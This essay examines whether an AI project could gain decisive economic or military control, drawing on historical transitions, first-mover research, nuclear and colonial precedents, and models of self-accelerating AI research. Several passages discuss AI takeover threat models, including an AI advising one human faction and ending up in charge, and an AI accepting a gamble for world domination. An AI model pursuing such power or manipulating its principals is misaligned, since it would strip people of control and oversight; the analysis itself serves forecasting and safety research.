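In the comments on Overcoming Bias, Hanson agreed that inequality of wealth per person was at an all-time high, but said this was mainly because the rich had become so much richer while the poorest stayed at subsistence level. By Maddison's figures, average income roughly tripled between 1820 and 1998 even in Africa, the poorest region. Britain also lost its lead as other countries industrialised, and by the end of the twentieth century it produced only about 3% of world output. This fits a prediction that everyone grows richer, but at different rates.

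The evidence on power is worse for the moderate-inequality view. Moderate inequality is supposed to leave nobody able to dictate to the rest, but for much of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries European governments dictated to most of Africa and much of Asia. Europeans already held a third of the world's land in 1800, so industry doesn't explain all of this, but it did help them take most of what remained. No single country controlled everything, and the European powers fought one another, so the outcome looks most like a win for a bloc whose members never agreed to act together.

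Jean-Paul Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, uses colonialism as a precedent for what AI could do. He compares the process he fears to the cultural devastation of indigenous societies, and warns that without countermeasures inequality would far exceed anything in history. Hanson's figures for descendants give no reason to expect this, because one group can rule another without replacing its population, as the British did in India for generations.

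A more hopeful reader of Overcoming Bias suggested that markets shrink such gaps, because people spend far more on making inventions widely available than on inventing them. He wrote that if the arms trade had been well developed in 1500, the Zulus would have had cheap guns by the time the British arrived. The Zulus didn't have them, which suggests that a technology can exist for centuries without reaching the people who most need it.

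### Farming in wealth

In a 2025 lecture, summarised in Bradford DeLong's *The Origin & Future of Economic Inequality*, the economist Samuel Bowles said that wealth was no more unequal among early farmers than among foragers. Early farmers stored food communally, avoided burials that would glorify a dynasty, and sometimes destroyed valuable property so that nobody could inherit it. Inequality jumped only around 3000 BCE, thousands of years after farming began, when ox-drawn ploughs made land scarce, early states protected property, and slavery made labour something people could inherit.

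Bowles's model shows why inheritance matters so much. Suppose people inherit a fraction *β* of their parents' advantage or disadvantage in wealth (on a logarithmic scale), and good or bad luck adds a random amount. Inequality then settles at a level proportional to

1/(1 − *β*²).

With the same amount of luck, this rises from 1.3 when *β* is 0.5 to 5.3 when *β* is 0.9, or about four times as high. Skills and friendships are harder to pass on than land or slaves, so inequality rose when land and slaves became the main sources of wealth.

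Bowles finds no clear trend in wealth inequality since the Bronze Age, but DeLong suspects that a measure that barely changes through so many upheavals may be missing what matters. Bowles also compares people within societies, so his figures don't show how much richer farmers were than neighbouring foragers. They do suggest, though, that the biggest winners from farming were owners and rulers who lived much later, few of whom could claim to be pioneers.

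If we compare incomes between regions, the trend from farming to industry counts against Hanson's argument. Farming produced a gap of about three to one over ten thousand years, while industry produced a gap of 19 to one in less than two hundred.

### How much the record can support

If the size of the pioneers' gain were unrelated to when a transition happened, four gains would still fall steadily one time in 24, or about 4%. A falling series would therefore be reasonable evidence for a trend if Hanson had chosen his cases and his measure in advance. But someone who could choose among three unrelated measures would find at least one falling series about 12% of the time. With only the human, farming and industrial cases, the chance for a single measure is one in six.

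The choice of cases varied. *History of Transition Inequality* begins with multicellular life, while *Outside View of Singularity*, posted the next day, begins with animal brains. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson added a possible earlier era in which the universe itself grew, and said that identifying the two oldest transitions was very speculative. The universe's growth had no obvious pioneers, so that case can't support the trend.

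Another problem is the time people need to adopt something new. One reader of Overcoming Bias imagined a country that needs a generation to overcome its fear of AI. In 25 years, an industrial economy doubles less than twice, but an economy that doubled every month would double 300 times. Past latecomers could hesitate for a generation and still catch up, but we can infer little from that about a transition in which hesitating for a year might be too long.

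The most important difference may be who does the producing. Farming and industry changed how people worked, but people still did the producing. A forager's child could learn to farm, and Japan could build factories. In earlier transitions, the new producers were a different kind of creature, which the old kind could not learn to become. These are also the transitions where Hanson finds that the pioneers' descendants took almost everything.

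An AI transition would mix the two patterns. A company or country without AI can buy it, copy it or steal it, so competition between groups of people could resemble the spread of industry. But a person can't become an AI, so competition between people and machines could be more like the older cases. A commenter on Overcoming Bias quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1988 that the machines' takeover would be complete once they could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help. As long as they need people for any of these, industry is probably the better guide to who would gain, and the inequality in income and power that came with industry was far from moderate.

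## What first movers kept in markets, arms races and conquests

The world economy has moved to a new growth mode only a few times, but companies, armies and expeditions have often had a technical lead over their rivals. We can learn from these smaller cases how much of the benefit a leader usually keeps and when a lead allows control over the people who are behind, but not how fast an AI-driven economy would grow.

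### Innovators and pioneers

The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators kept only about 2% of the social value of their innovations. He studied American businesses outside farming between 1948 and 2001, and compared the gains from better technology with the extra profits businesses earned from it. Nearly all the rest went to customers through lower prices. If the inventors of AI kept the same share, and AI raised world output from 100 units to 200, they would keep about two of the extra 100 units.

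Nordhaus's estimate is an average, so a few innovators may have kept far more. It also comes from businesses that sold what they made and had competitors who could copy it. A project that kept its AI secret and used it only in-house would be trying to avoid both, and we can't infer from the estimate whether it would succeed.

Many studies had found that the first company in a market ended up with about 30% of it. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, suspected that this research left out the companies that failed. The most widely used database covered only survivors, and 52% of the firms in it described themselves as pioneers. Golder and Tellis instead used articles and books written while each market was new to identify the first company to sell in each of 36 product categories, from chewing gum to video games.

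| Position by 1990 | First company to sell | Early leader |
|---|---|---|
| Had failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Led the market | 11% | 53% |

Early leaders, the companies with the largest share when a market started to grow, entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, or five years after in markets that began after the Second World War. In personal computers, for example, MITS was first in 1975, but IBM, which entered in 1981, led the market in 1990.

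Golder and Tellis chose two of their three samples in ways that favoured pioneers, so the high failure rate is probably not a result of picking unlucky markets. The comparison with early leaders is less fair, because a company counts as an early leader only if it has already overtaken its competitors, so its later success is unsurprising. The table therefore doesn't show that waiting is better, only that being first is not enough.

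The results also depend on how broadly one defines a market. Lieberman and Montgomery (2012), in *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, object that Golder and Tellis treated Xerox as a latecomer to copying machines when it was the pioneer of plain-paper copying. Counting Xerox as a pioneer would only raise the number of pioneers still in the lead from four to five out of 36. But with narrow enough categories, every market leader would count as a pioneer.

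In their review of later research, Lieberman and Montgomery found that pioneers usually gain market share for a while. Among money market funds, which are easy to imitate, the first fund of a new kind had 29% of the market on average, the second 19% and the third 6%. The evidence on survival is mixed. One large study found that pioneers earned higher profits than followers for 12 to 14 years and lower profits after that. According to *Order of market entry and survival risk*, a Purdue University dissertation, pioneering a really new product is riskier than pioneering a small improvement because nobody yet knows what customers will want or whether the technology can provide it.

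### Competitors arrive sooner than they used to

Lieberman and Montgomery also cite a study of 46 major product innovations. At the start of the twentieth century, almost 33 years passed on average before a competitor entered the market. For innovations introduced between 1967 and 1986, the average was 3.4 years.

The size of the lead these delays allowed depends on how quickly the economy doubled. Around 1900, world output grew by about 2% a year and doubled in roughly 35 years. A leader growing at that rate with a 33-year head start would be almost twice as large as its follower. In the 1970s, when output doubled in about 15 years, a head start of 3.4 years would put the leader only 17% ahead. So competitors' response time fell much faster than the doubling time, as Hanson's explanation of moderate inequality requires.

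If the economy doubled every month, competitors would have to respond within about a week to keep the leader's advantage at 17%. No response in the business record is nearly that fast, and entering a market does not necessarily mean matching the leader's product. The trend favors Hanson's side, but it would have to continue much further to reach that speed.

Imitating is also easier than inventing. Studies from the 1980s cited in the same review found that imitators could duplicate a patented innovation for about 65% of the pioneer's cost, and that they duplicated 60% of such innovations within four years. Kokotajlo recalls that England passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the blueprints and know-how. He thinks an AI project could keep its secrets better than an entire economy can.

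### When an early lead lasts

Lieberman and Montgomery argue that first movers keep an advantage only under certain conditions, and list four. AI sellers seem to meet each only partly.

| Condition | How far sellers of AI meet it |
|---|---|
| The company can keep its technology from rivals | Partly. A company can keep a model on its own servers, but researchers change jobs and customers can study the model's answers. |
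| The company can take scarce resources first | Partly. Advanced chips, electricity and experienced researchers are scarce, but several companies can afford them. |
| Customers find it costly to switch | Weakly for simple questions, and more strongly once a business has built its software and records around one AI. |
| The product becomes more valuable as more people use it | Weakly. A chatbot is about as useful to someone whose friends use a different one, though popular AIs attract more data and compatible software. |

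The last condition is a *network effect*. A study of 45 office products and household goods found that network effects shortened pioneers' survival on average, contrary to the common assumption that they protect whoever starts first. They did help larger pioneers and those whose products were more radical or technologically intense, and the main AI companies fit that description fairly well. Another study found that strong network effects protected pioneers when a product worked with its own earlier versions but not with rivals' products. AI companies don't have much of this protection, because customers can ask any company's chatbot the same question in ordinary language.

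Increasing returns can also come from reinvestment. Samsung earned high profits at the start of each generation of memory chips, while it had few competitors, and used them to be first in the next generation. This is the closest business parallel to an AI project that uses each system to build a better one. But a new generation can also ruin the leader, as when Digital Equipment Corporation, which pioneered the minicomputer, failed after personal computers replaced minicomputers. Different companies have repeatedly taken the lead in AI models, so none has yet repeated Samsung's success.

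Large companies have nevertheless been winning more of their markets. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, used American census data on firms in six sectors from 1982 to 2012 (from 1992 for finance and for utilities and transportation). In a typical manufacturing industry, the four largest firms had about 43% of sales, and their share grew by one percentage point every five years. In retail it grew by more than two. Productivity grew faster in the industries that became more concentrated, so the researchers doubt that weaker competition law was the main cause. They think concentration rose because customers now find the best offer more easily and because large firms can spread the cost of expensive software over more sales.

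Training an AI model is expensive, but making another copy of it costs almost nothing, so we might expect a few very large sellers of AI. But a *superstar firm*, the economists' term for a highly productive market leader, need not be a pioneer, and it usually dominates only its own line of business. Autor and colleagues found that a firm among the top four in one industry in 1982 was also among the top four in 0.37 other industries on average. By 2012 this average had fallen to 0.24. They regard Amazon, which is increasingly dominant in several industries, as an exception.

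AI could reverse that trend because the same system can write software, handle legal work and design machines. A company that dominated AI might then compete in most industries at once. That would make it extremely rich, but it would still depend on courts to enforce its contracts and on governments to leave its data centres alone.

### Races for strategic technologies

A military lead can matter far more than its economic value suggests. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists the years in which countries first acquired several strategic technologies. The table gives the gap between the first and second country for five of these technologies, using test and launch dates where these are clear.

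| Technology | First | Second | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | Less than a month |
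| Missile with separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | About 5 years |

It is somewhat generous to count the 1953 Soviet bomb as a hydrogen bomb, as the second entry does, because most of its energy did not come from fusion. The Soviet Union tested a full two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955, three years after the Americans.

None of these leads gave either country control of the other. They are typical of the leads writers on AI have in mind, since Kokotajlo thought 0.3 to 3 years could be decisive in a fast enough takeoff. He has cited the atomic bomb as evidence that such a lead could survive spying, because the Soviet Union had spies inside the American project and still needed four more years. But the Soviet Union also had to find uranium and build reactors, which takes years even with good instructions. A thief who stole a finished AI model could run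 it immediately on any suitable chips, so the nuclear case probably makes AI secrets look safer than they would be.

### Why the nuclear monopoly did not become world control

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years. In the comments under *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace 2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one reader suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities with its first few bombs and quickly building more. Another doubted this because the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and had good air defences in 1945. This reader thought that losing a few more cities might only have driven the Soviet Union to occupy the rest of Europe.

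The record of the first few years supports the doubter. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in mid-1948, and few aircraft that could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon secretly studied a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities. They expected the attack to kill about 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but they did not expect it to make the Soviet Union surrender or to prevent a Soviet invasion of Western Europe.

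Scarcity and lack of capability are therefore enough to explain why the United States did not take over in 1946. They explain less by 1950, when it had about 300 bombs and the Soviet Union about five. Some Americans were calling for a preventive war, but President Truman rejected the idea. He had moral objections, and the war would also have been long and costly, so we can't easily tell how much of his decision came from moral restraint and how much from doubt about winning.

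Another member of the reading group cited Bostrom's point about attitudes to risk. A government offered an even chance of ruling the world or being destroyed would probably refuse, but an AI that cared only about the size of the prize might accept. KatjaGrace added that even if the bomb could have brought world domination, the winner would have been a country that already made up a large part of the world. A small group within the United States could hardly have done the same.

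Scarcity could limit an AI's owner less than it limited the builders of the first atomic bombs. Once the AI exists, its owner can copy it as fast as chips allow, whereas every early bomb needed its own uranium or plutonium. But if control required new weapons, someone would still have to build enough of them first.

### Victory without control

Longer technical leads have produced lopsided victories. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, uses the 1991 Gulf War as an example of a 20- to 30-year lead. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to prepare its defences, but the American-led coalition defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could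 be just as decisive.

But the coalition did not try to govern Iraq, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years. In Afghanistan, where most heavy weapons in 2001 dated from before 1989, the Americans tried to decide who governed, but the Taliban returned to power after 20 years. A side with a technical lead can destroy an army quickly and still be unable to make people obey afterwards. An AI that could also police a country, or one that didn't care whether anybody obeyed, might not have this problem.

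Armies also depend on the economy around them. Kokotajlo claimed that Germany in 1939 could have conquered the world of 1910, because weapons became obsolete so quickly. The best warships of 1850, for example, were useless against the iron-hulled steamships of 1860. But tanks sent back to 1910 would soon run out of fuel and spare parts, which nobody there could supply in quantity. Kokotajlo thought the Germans could have taken Western Europe before that happened and reorganised its industry. A secret AI project would likewise have to win before its supplies ran out, or find a way to produce more.

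### A few hundred soldiers

Some very small forces did gain control of large territories. In later work, Kokotajlo used three of them as precedents for an AI takeover. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque, who commanded Portuguese fleets in the Indian Ocean, took Goa, Malacca and Hormuz between 1507 and 1515, never with more than a few thousand men.

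A member of the reading group had already cited Cortés and Pizarro, arguing that two such conquests could not be a fluke. Others replied that the Spanish carried diseases local people had no immunity to, and that far more than a few hundred people fought on their side. Both replies are well supported. Smallpox struck the Aztec capital in 1520, and an epidemic had probably killed an earlier Inca emperor, setting off a civil war between his sons just before Pizarro arrived. Tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs joined Cortés's final siege.

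Albuquerque's case is useful because people around the Indian Ocean already had much the same diseases as Europeans, so epidemics did not help the Portuguese. His small force had better naval guns and used quarrels between local rulers. It took ports, gained control of trade routes and taxed shipping, but did not conquer the large states inland.

In the reading group's comments, Kokotajlo accepted that the Spanish had local help and answered that an AI would too. An AI takeover might look like a third world war between groups of people, with the AI advising one side and ending up in charge. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an AI would have to fight all of humanity by itself, but it makes the outcome depend on how divided people are and whether they notice what their adviser is doing. People today have read about what happened to the allies of European empires, which the Tlaxcalans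 had never seen.

These three men are also famous because they won. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528 with similar weapons, and only four of them returned. Counting only the successful expeditions makes conquest look easy, just as counting only surviving companies made pioneering look profitable.

The conquerors didn't keep much control either. The Spanish crown soon took the government of Mexico away from Cortés, and rival Spaniards killed Pizarro in 1541. The empire went to a state with ships, money and officials rather than to the small groups that had won the battles. If AI followed this pattern, a project's own government would be the most likely to end up in control, unless the AI no longer needed anything from that government.

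### Whether rivals would strike first

Unlike the Aztecs and Incas, who did not know what was coming, governments today are watching AI closely. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the technology executive Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that no major power would let another build an AI that could dominate it. Rivals would spy on the project and secretly damage its training runs. If that failed, they could attack its power supply or bomb its data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. Each country would hold back because it expected the others to sabotage any attempt to race ahead.

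Critics such as the forecaster Peter Wildeford doubt that this would be as stable as nuclear deterrence. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but there is no obvious moment when an AI project becomes threatening enough to bomb. A rival might learn of a breakthrough too late, or might attack a project that was far from one. Sabotage might also only delay a project that has copies of its work in several places.

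*Situational Awareness* had already given reasons to think deterrence would fail. If a lead of months could be decisive, each side would be tempted to race ahead before the other could react. Aschenbrenner also thinks superintelligence could find hidden submarines and use swarms of tiny drones to disable a rival's nuclear weapons. Nobody has built such weapons, so this is much weaker evidence than the Gulf War. If other governments believed him, they would have more reason to attack early.

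Suppose a government thinks that a rival's project has a 10% chance of giving the rival control, and that an attack has a 50% chance of preventing this. The attack would reduce the risk by five percentage points. That may seem worth it if the attack is a secret computer virus, but not if it is likely to start a nuclear war. Deterrence would therefore depend heavily on whether low-risk, deniable sabotage works.

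Countries have differed on whether to attack a rival's nuclear programme. The United States considered attacking China's in the early 1960s but decided against it. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq then moved its weapons work to secret sites and expanded it.

A company's own government can also seize its assets. Commenting in 2014, Christiano thought that a firm rich enough to dominate the economy was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to succeed in stealing everyone else's. He made an exception for an abrupt change in what is valuable. The AI research of a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might come to be worth 90% of them before anyone had thought to confiscate it.

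All these threats work best against projects that others can find. A data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide and easy to attack. But if Byrnes is right that about ten chips could be enough, no government would know which building to watch.

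## Whether AI research can speed itself up inside one organisation

Most leads in markets and arms races were too short to give anyone control. An AI project could do more with a lead of the same length if its own AI sped up its research. For such a local takeoff, the project's gains have to come in very large jumps or compound very quickly. Each AI also has to help build a better one without the project waiting for chips, data or ideas from outside.

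The second condition matters for who would win. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) think an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would probably concentrate power in one country or company. If AI also had to speed up chip design and production, the gains would be spread across many countries and industries. Progress could become extremely fast either way, but only the software-driven explosion could happen almost entirely within one company.

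### Simple systems and steady progress

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero was evidence against Hanson's view that capable AI needs many small advances and specialised parts. ("Foom" is a nickname for a local takeoff.) Earlier versions of AlphaGo were trained on games between human experts, and used one neural network to suggest moves and another to evaluate positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network, learned only by playing against itself, and became superhuman after three days.

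Yudkowsky pointed out that DeepMind had thrown away centuries of human knowledge about Go and produced a stronger player. It had also pulled ahead without specialised components from many other companies. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human, without redesigning themselves. Yudkowsky said he would have lost money betting against progress that fast.

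Hanson replied that programmers have long had simple, general tools that outperform people, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting lines to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was another. Most real problems need complicated combinations of such tools, so he doubted that finding one more would put a small team far ahead.

One reader of the exchange said they would move toward Yudkowsky's view if AI systems kept becoming more capable without becoming more complex. This has largely happened. In a later comment under Yudkowsky's post, Kokotajlo wrote that much the same was true of GPT-2 and GPT-3, two of OpenAI's early language models. They combined a very simple standard design with a lot of computing power, and beat all sorts of more specialised programs.

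But a simple system can still improve gradually. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen fairly steadily since 2024, by about 15 points a year. Claude Opus 4.8, made by the AI company Anthropic, scored one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, which is about three and a half weeks of progress at that rate. No jump in this record looks large enough to put one company years ahead.

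Single abilities can improve much more abruptly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a test in which an AI has to reproduce a published paper's results from that paper's code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had almost reached the top score fifteen months later. An average over many tests could hide a similar jump in an ability that matters for gaining control, such as hacking.

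Some individual innovations are also large. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, cite an analysis of improvements that developers make after a language model's main training, such as better ways of prompting it. In a particular domain, a single improvement often helped as much as multiplying computing power by more than five, and occasionally by about 100. The efficiency of training language models doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a fivefold gain equals about a year and a half of average progress, and a hundredfold gain equals more than four years. These innovations give a limited advantage over rivals, because the gains apply to particular domains and anyone who hears about a better prompt can use it.

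The record therefore supports Yudkowsky's view that the systems can be simple and Hanson's view that their overall ability improves steadily. If one company does pull far ahead, compounding improvements are a more likely reason than a single enormous breakthrough.

### When progress feeds on itself

Eth and Davidson ask whether a software intelligence explosion could follow once AI can do every task in AI research. Their central quantity is *r*, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Software doubles when the same chips can do twice as much useful AI work. If *r* is 2, doubling the total research effort lets the same chips do four times as much useful work.

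They illustrate this with an imaginary AI that writes one paper a month. After two papers, its software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AIs. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two AIs need three months for the six papers, and four AIs need four and a half months for the 18, so progress slows down even though the number of AIs grows. Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later doubling takes 50% more papers than the one before. Two AIs finish the second doubling in a month and a half, four AIs finish the third in just over a month, and every later doubling would happen within eight months of the start.

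In general, each doubling of software takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last, but twice as many AIs are available to do it. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. If *r* is above 1, this number is below 1 and progress accelerates. If *r* is below 1, progress fades. The table shows how much this matters when the first doubling takes 30 days and *r* stays constant.

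| *r* | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time until software is about 1,000 times as good |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 84 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 4.4 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 months |
| 1.4 | 0.82 times | 4.8 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 3.3 months |
| 3 | 0.63 times | 2.7 months |

No program can improve forever, so *r* must eventually fall to zero. Eth and Davidson see no reason why improvement should stop only slightly above human ability. Humans were the first animals clever enough to do science, and are probably not the cleverest animals possible.

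Progress that eventually slows can still be fast at first. With *r* at 0.7, software becomes about 30 times as good in the first ten months. Eth and Davidson think this may be similar to a year of today's progress from better software and more chips combined, though it would start from AI that could already do all AI research. So even if *r* were just below 1, which would rule out an explosion, a burst of progress could still help one company.

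The first doubling may also take more or less than 30 days. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency now doubles about every six months, and guess that fully automating AI research would shorten this to a month or two. A company with enough chips to train such an AI could then use them to run perhaps millions of copies. The first copies might be slow, though. If each had to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

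### Estimates on both sides of 1

Nobody can yet measure *r* for AIs that do all the research, but we can measure it for people by comparing how fast software efficiency and research effort grow. The efficiency of computer algorithms of all kinds has typically improved by 28% a year on large problems. The number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, which makes *r* about 4. Eth and Davidson warn that this figure is especially rough. They put more weight on estimates from Epoch AI, which measured effort by the number of researchers in a field.

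| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method for finding the best allocation of resources) | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Learning by trial and error, measured by the data needed | 1.6 |
| Solving logical puzzles with true-or-false variables | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson consider computer vision the most relevant of these, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. They raise their estimate by perhaps a factor of two because better training combines with improvements made after training, and by perhaps another factor of two because measures of efficiency don't capture entirely new abilities. Their best guess is then about 1 to 4. They lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had more chips every year, and researchers in a software explosion would not.

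Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a similar range of 0.4 to 3.6 in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They gave about a 60% chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and only about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten.

These ranges are too wide to settle the argument. In the table of doubling times, an *r* between 0.5 and 2 could mean anything from 84 years to a little over three months. The last three adjustments, which determine how much of the range lies above 1, are also based on judgement rather than direct measurement. Ho and Whitfill reach a similar conclusion in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Their estimates for computer vision, language models and learning by trial and error all leave a good chance that *r* is above 1, but they are very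 uncertain, partly because the available measures of research effort and software progress are poor.

### More researchers, the same chips

AI researchers need chips as well as ideas, because they usually have to train a model to find out whether an idea works. In 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research and development computing power for the final training of its models, and the rest for experiments. If a company suddenly had a hundred times as many researchers, most of them might have to wait for chips.

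How much this would slow them depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose researchers and chips start out equally important, then the number of researchers rises a hundredfold while the number of chips stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research output |
|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times as much |
| 1 | 10 times as much |
| 0.5 | 2 times as much |
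| 0 | No change |

At 0.5, even an unlimited number of researchers could only double the output. At zero, extra researchers are useless without extra chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity from how AI companies responded when the price of computing changed relative to wages. If one input can easily replace the other, companies will spend a larger share of their budgets on whichever becomes cheaper. In their main model, researchers and chips were strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips would not necessarily stop an intelligence explosion.

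Their other model accounted for the growing size of experiments at the scale of the best models. A company that doubles its chips can't run more of these experiments if each one needs twice as many. In this model the elasticity was about zero, and extra AI researchers would achieve little. Whitfill and Wu had limited data on wages and computing, so their two models mainly show that the answer depends on whether researchers need to test their ideas at full scale.

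Eth and Davidson think limited computing power for experiments may not prevent AI research from speeding itself up. Small models can provide evidence about large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers could also choose experiments more carefully, find mistakes before running them and stop each one as soon as the result was clear. As software improves, the same chips can run more experiments of a given difficulty.

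The strongest evidence against relying on small experiments is a study by Hans Gundlach and others, cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). It found that better algorithms improved training efficiency by a factor of about 1.5 a year for small models, but 2.5 a year at the largest scale. Some ideas apparently help only with a lot of computing power.

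In an extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues, an AI's capability is the amount of computing used to train it multiplied by the smaller of that amount and the quality of its algorithms. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. Raising the quality of the algorithms to a million would not increase capability until the company got more chips. Reality is probably less extreme, but if it is anything close to this, a software loop would soon stop.

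The months it can take to train a leading model could be another obstacle. Eth and Davidson answer that a company could use part of each efficiency gain to finish sooner. If training became 30 times as efficient, the next run could take a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective computing power. They therefore think training time is more likely to delay an explosion than prevent it.

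A company that runs short of chips can also sell its AI and use the revenue to buy more. AI companies already do this, and it can strengthen one company. But the company then depends on customers, who can switch to a rival, and on chipmakers and power suppliers, who can raise their prices or supply a rival. The same may be true of the outside firms that sell AI companies some of their data. Some researchers think data accounts for most of what looks like progress in algorithms.

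### The work that people still do

Until AI can do all AI research, people will limit how fast the research can speed itself up. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June 2026 that people inside Anthropic could not check code as fast as Claude wrote it. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time. If people have to do 10% of the work at their old speed, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast, and if they have to do only 1%, at most a hundred times as fast.

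A newer paper, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), builds this into a model of research. More efficient AI can do more work on the tasks it already handles, while more capable AI reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. The tasks are complements, so doing much more of one can't easily make up for doing too little of another. Running many more copies of an AI that can write code but can't choose good experiments would therefore speed up research by less than the increase in copies might suggest. The model leaves out the chips needed for training and experiments, so even a result that favoured self-acceleration wouldn't show that a company could do without more chips.

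Research can also speed up for a while and then stall because AI improves only some parts of the software. Suppose a program has two necessary steps that each use one unit of computing. If AI improves one step so that it needs almost no computing, the total falls from two units to about one and stays there until somebody improves the other step. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. People inside a company might not be able to tell the start of a spurt from the start of an explosion.

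### What the companies measured in 2026

Public tests can't show how much AI speeds up work inside a company, as Anthropic points out. The best available figures therefore come mostly from the companies themselves.

| Measure | Result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic, using its own models to make the ratings |
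| Code that Anthropic's engineers add per person per day | About 8 times as much in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic |
| Research decisions in which Claude did better than people | 50% for models from 2025, 64% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 | Anthropic |
| Productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported from using Claude | About 4 times | Anthropic, in a survey of its staff |
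| Productivity gain that technical workers reported from using AI | 1.4 to 2 times | METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing used to run AI that writes code | 100 times as much as six months earlier, in July 2026 | OpenAI |

Anthropic's figure of 26%, published in September 2026, is the most striking because it rose so much in six months. "Leads" means that Claude does most of the work on a task under human supervision, so people could still set the direction and catch mistakes. The figure also doesn't mean that research was 26% faster, because Claude might have been leading the easiest work, or work that people would not otherwise have bothered to do.

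Anthropic also reported finding no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. This is compatible with the eightfold increase in code. If writing code takes half of research time, doing it eight times as fast makes the whole process only about 1.8 times as fast. More code also does not necessarily mean more progress, since an AI may write longer programs than a person would.

All but one of these measurements come from companies that benefit if people believe their AI is extremely capable. These companies may also have reasons to play down a speed-up that would alarm governments, so we can't assume the figures are too high. Self-reports are a particular problem. In a 2025 METR study, AI tools made experienced programmers slower, even though the programmers believed the tools had made them faster.

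### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

In a September 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues used figures like these to ask whether AI progress could now keep accelerating without more people or chips. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" but seem to be getting stronger.

Their calculation follows one trip around the loop. Training efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they set *r* at 1. Tripling training efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch index by about seven points. For progress to sustain itself, those seven points must triple research effort again, so each point must add about 15% (continuously compounded, as are the other percentages here).

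To estimate how much each point adds, they compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher. They assume AI gave engineers little or no help in early 2025, and use the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in 2026. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. If the true gain was only twofold, at the top of METR's range for technical workers, the figure is about 4% per point.

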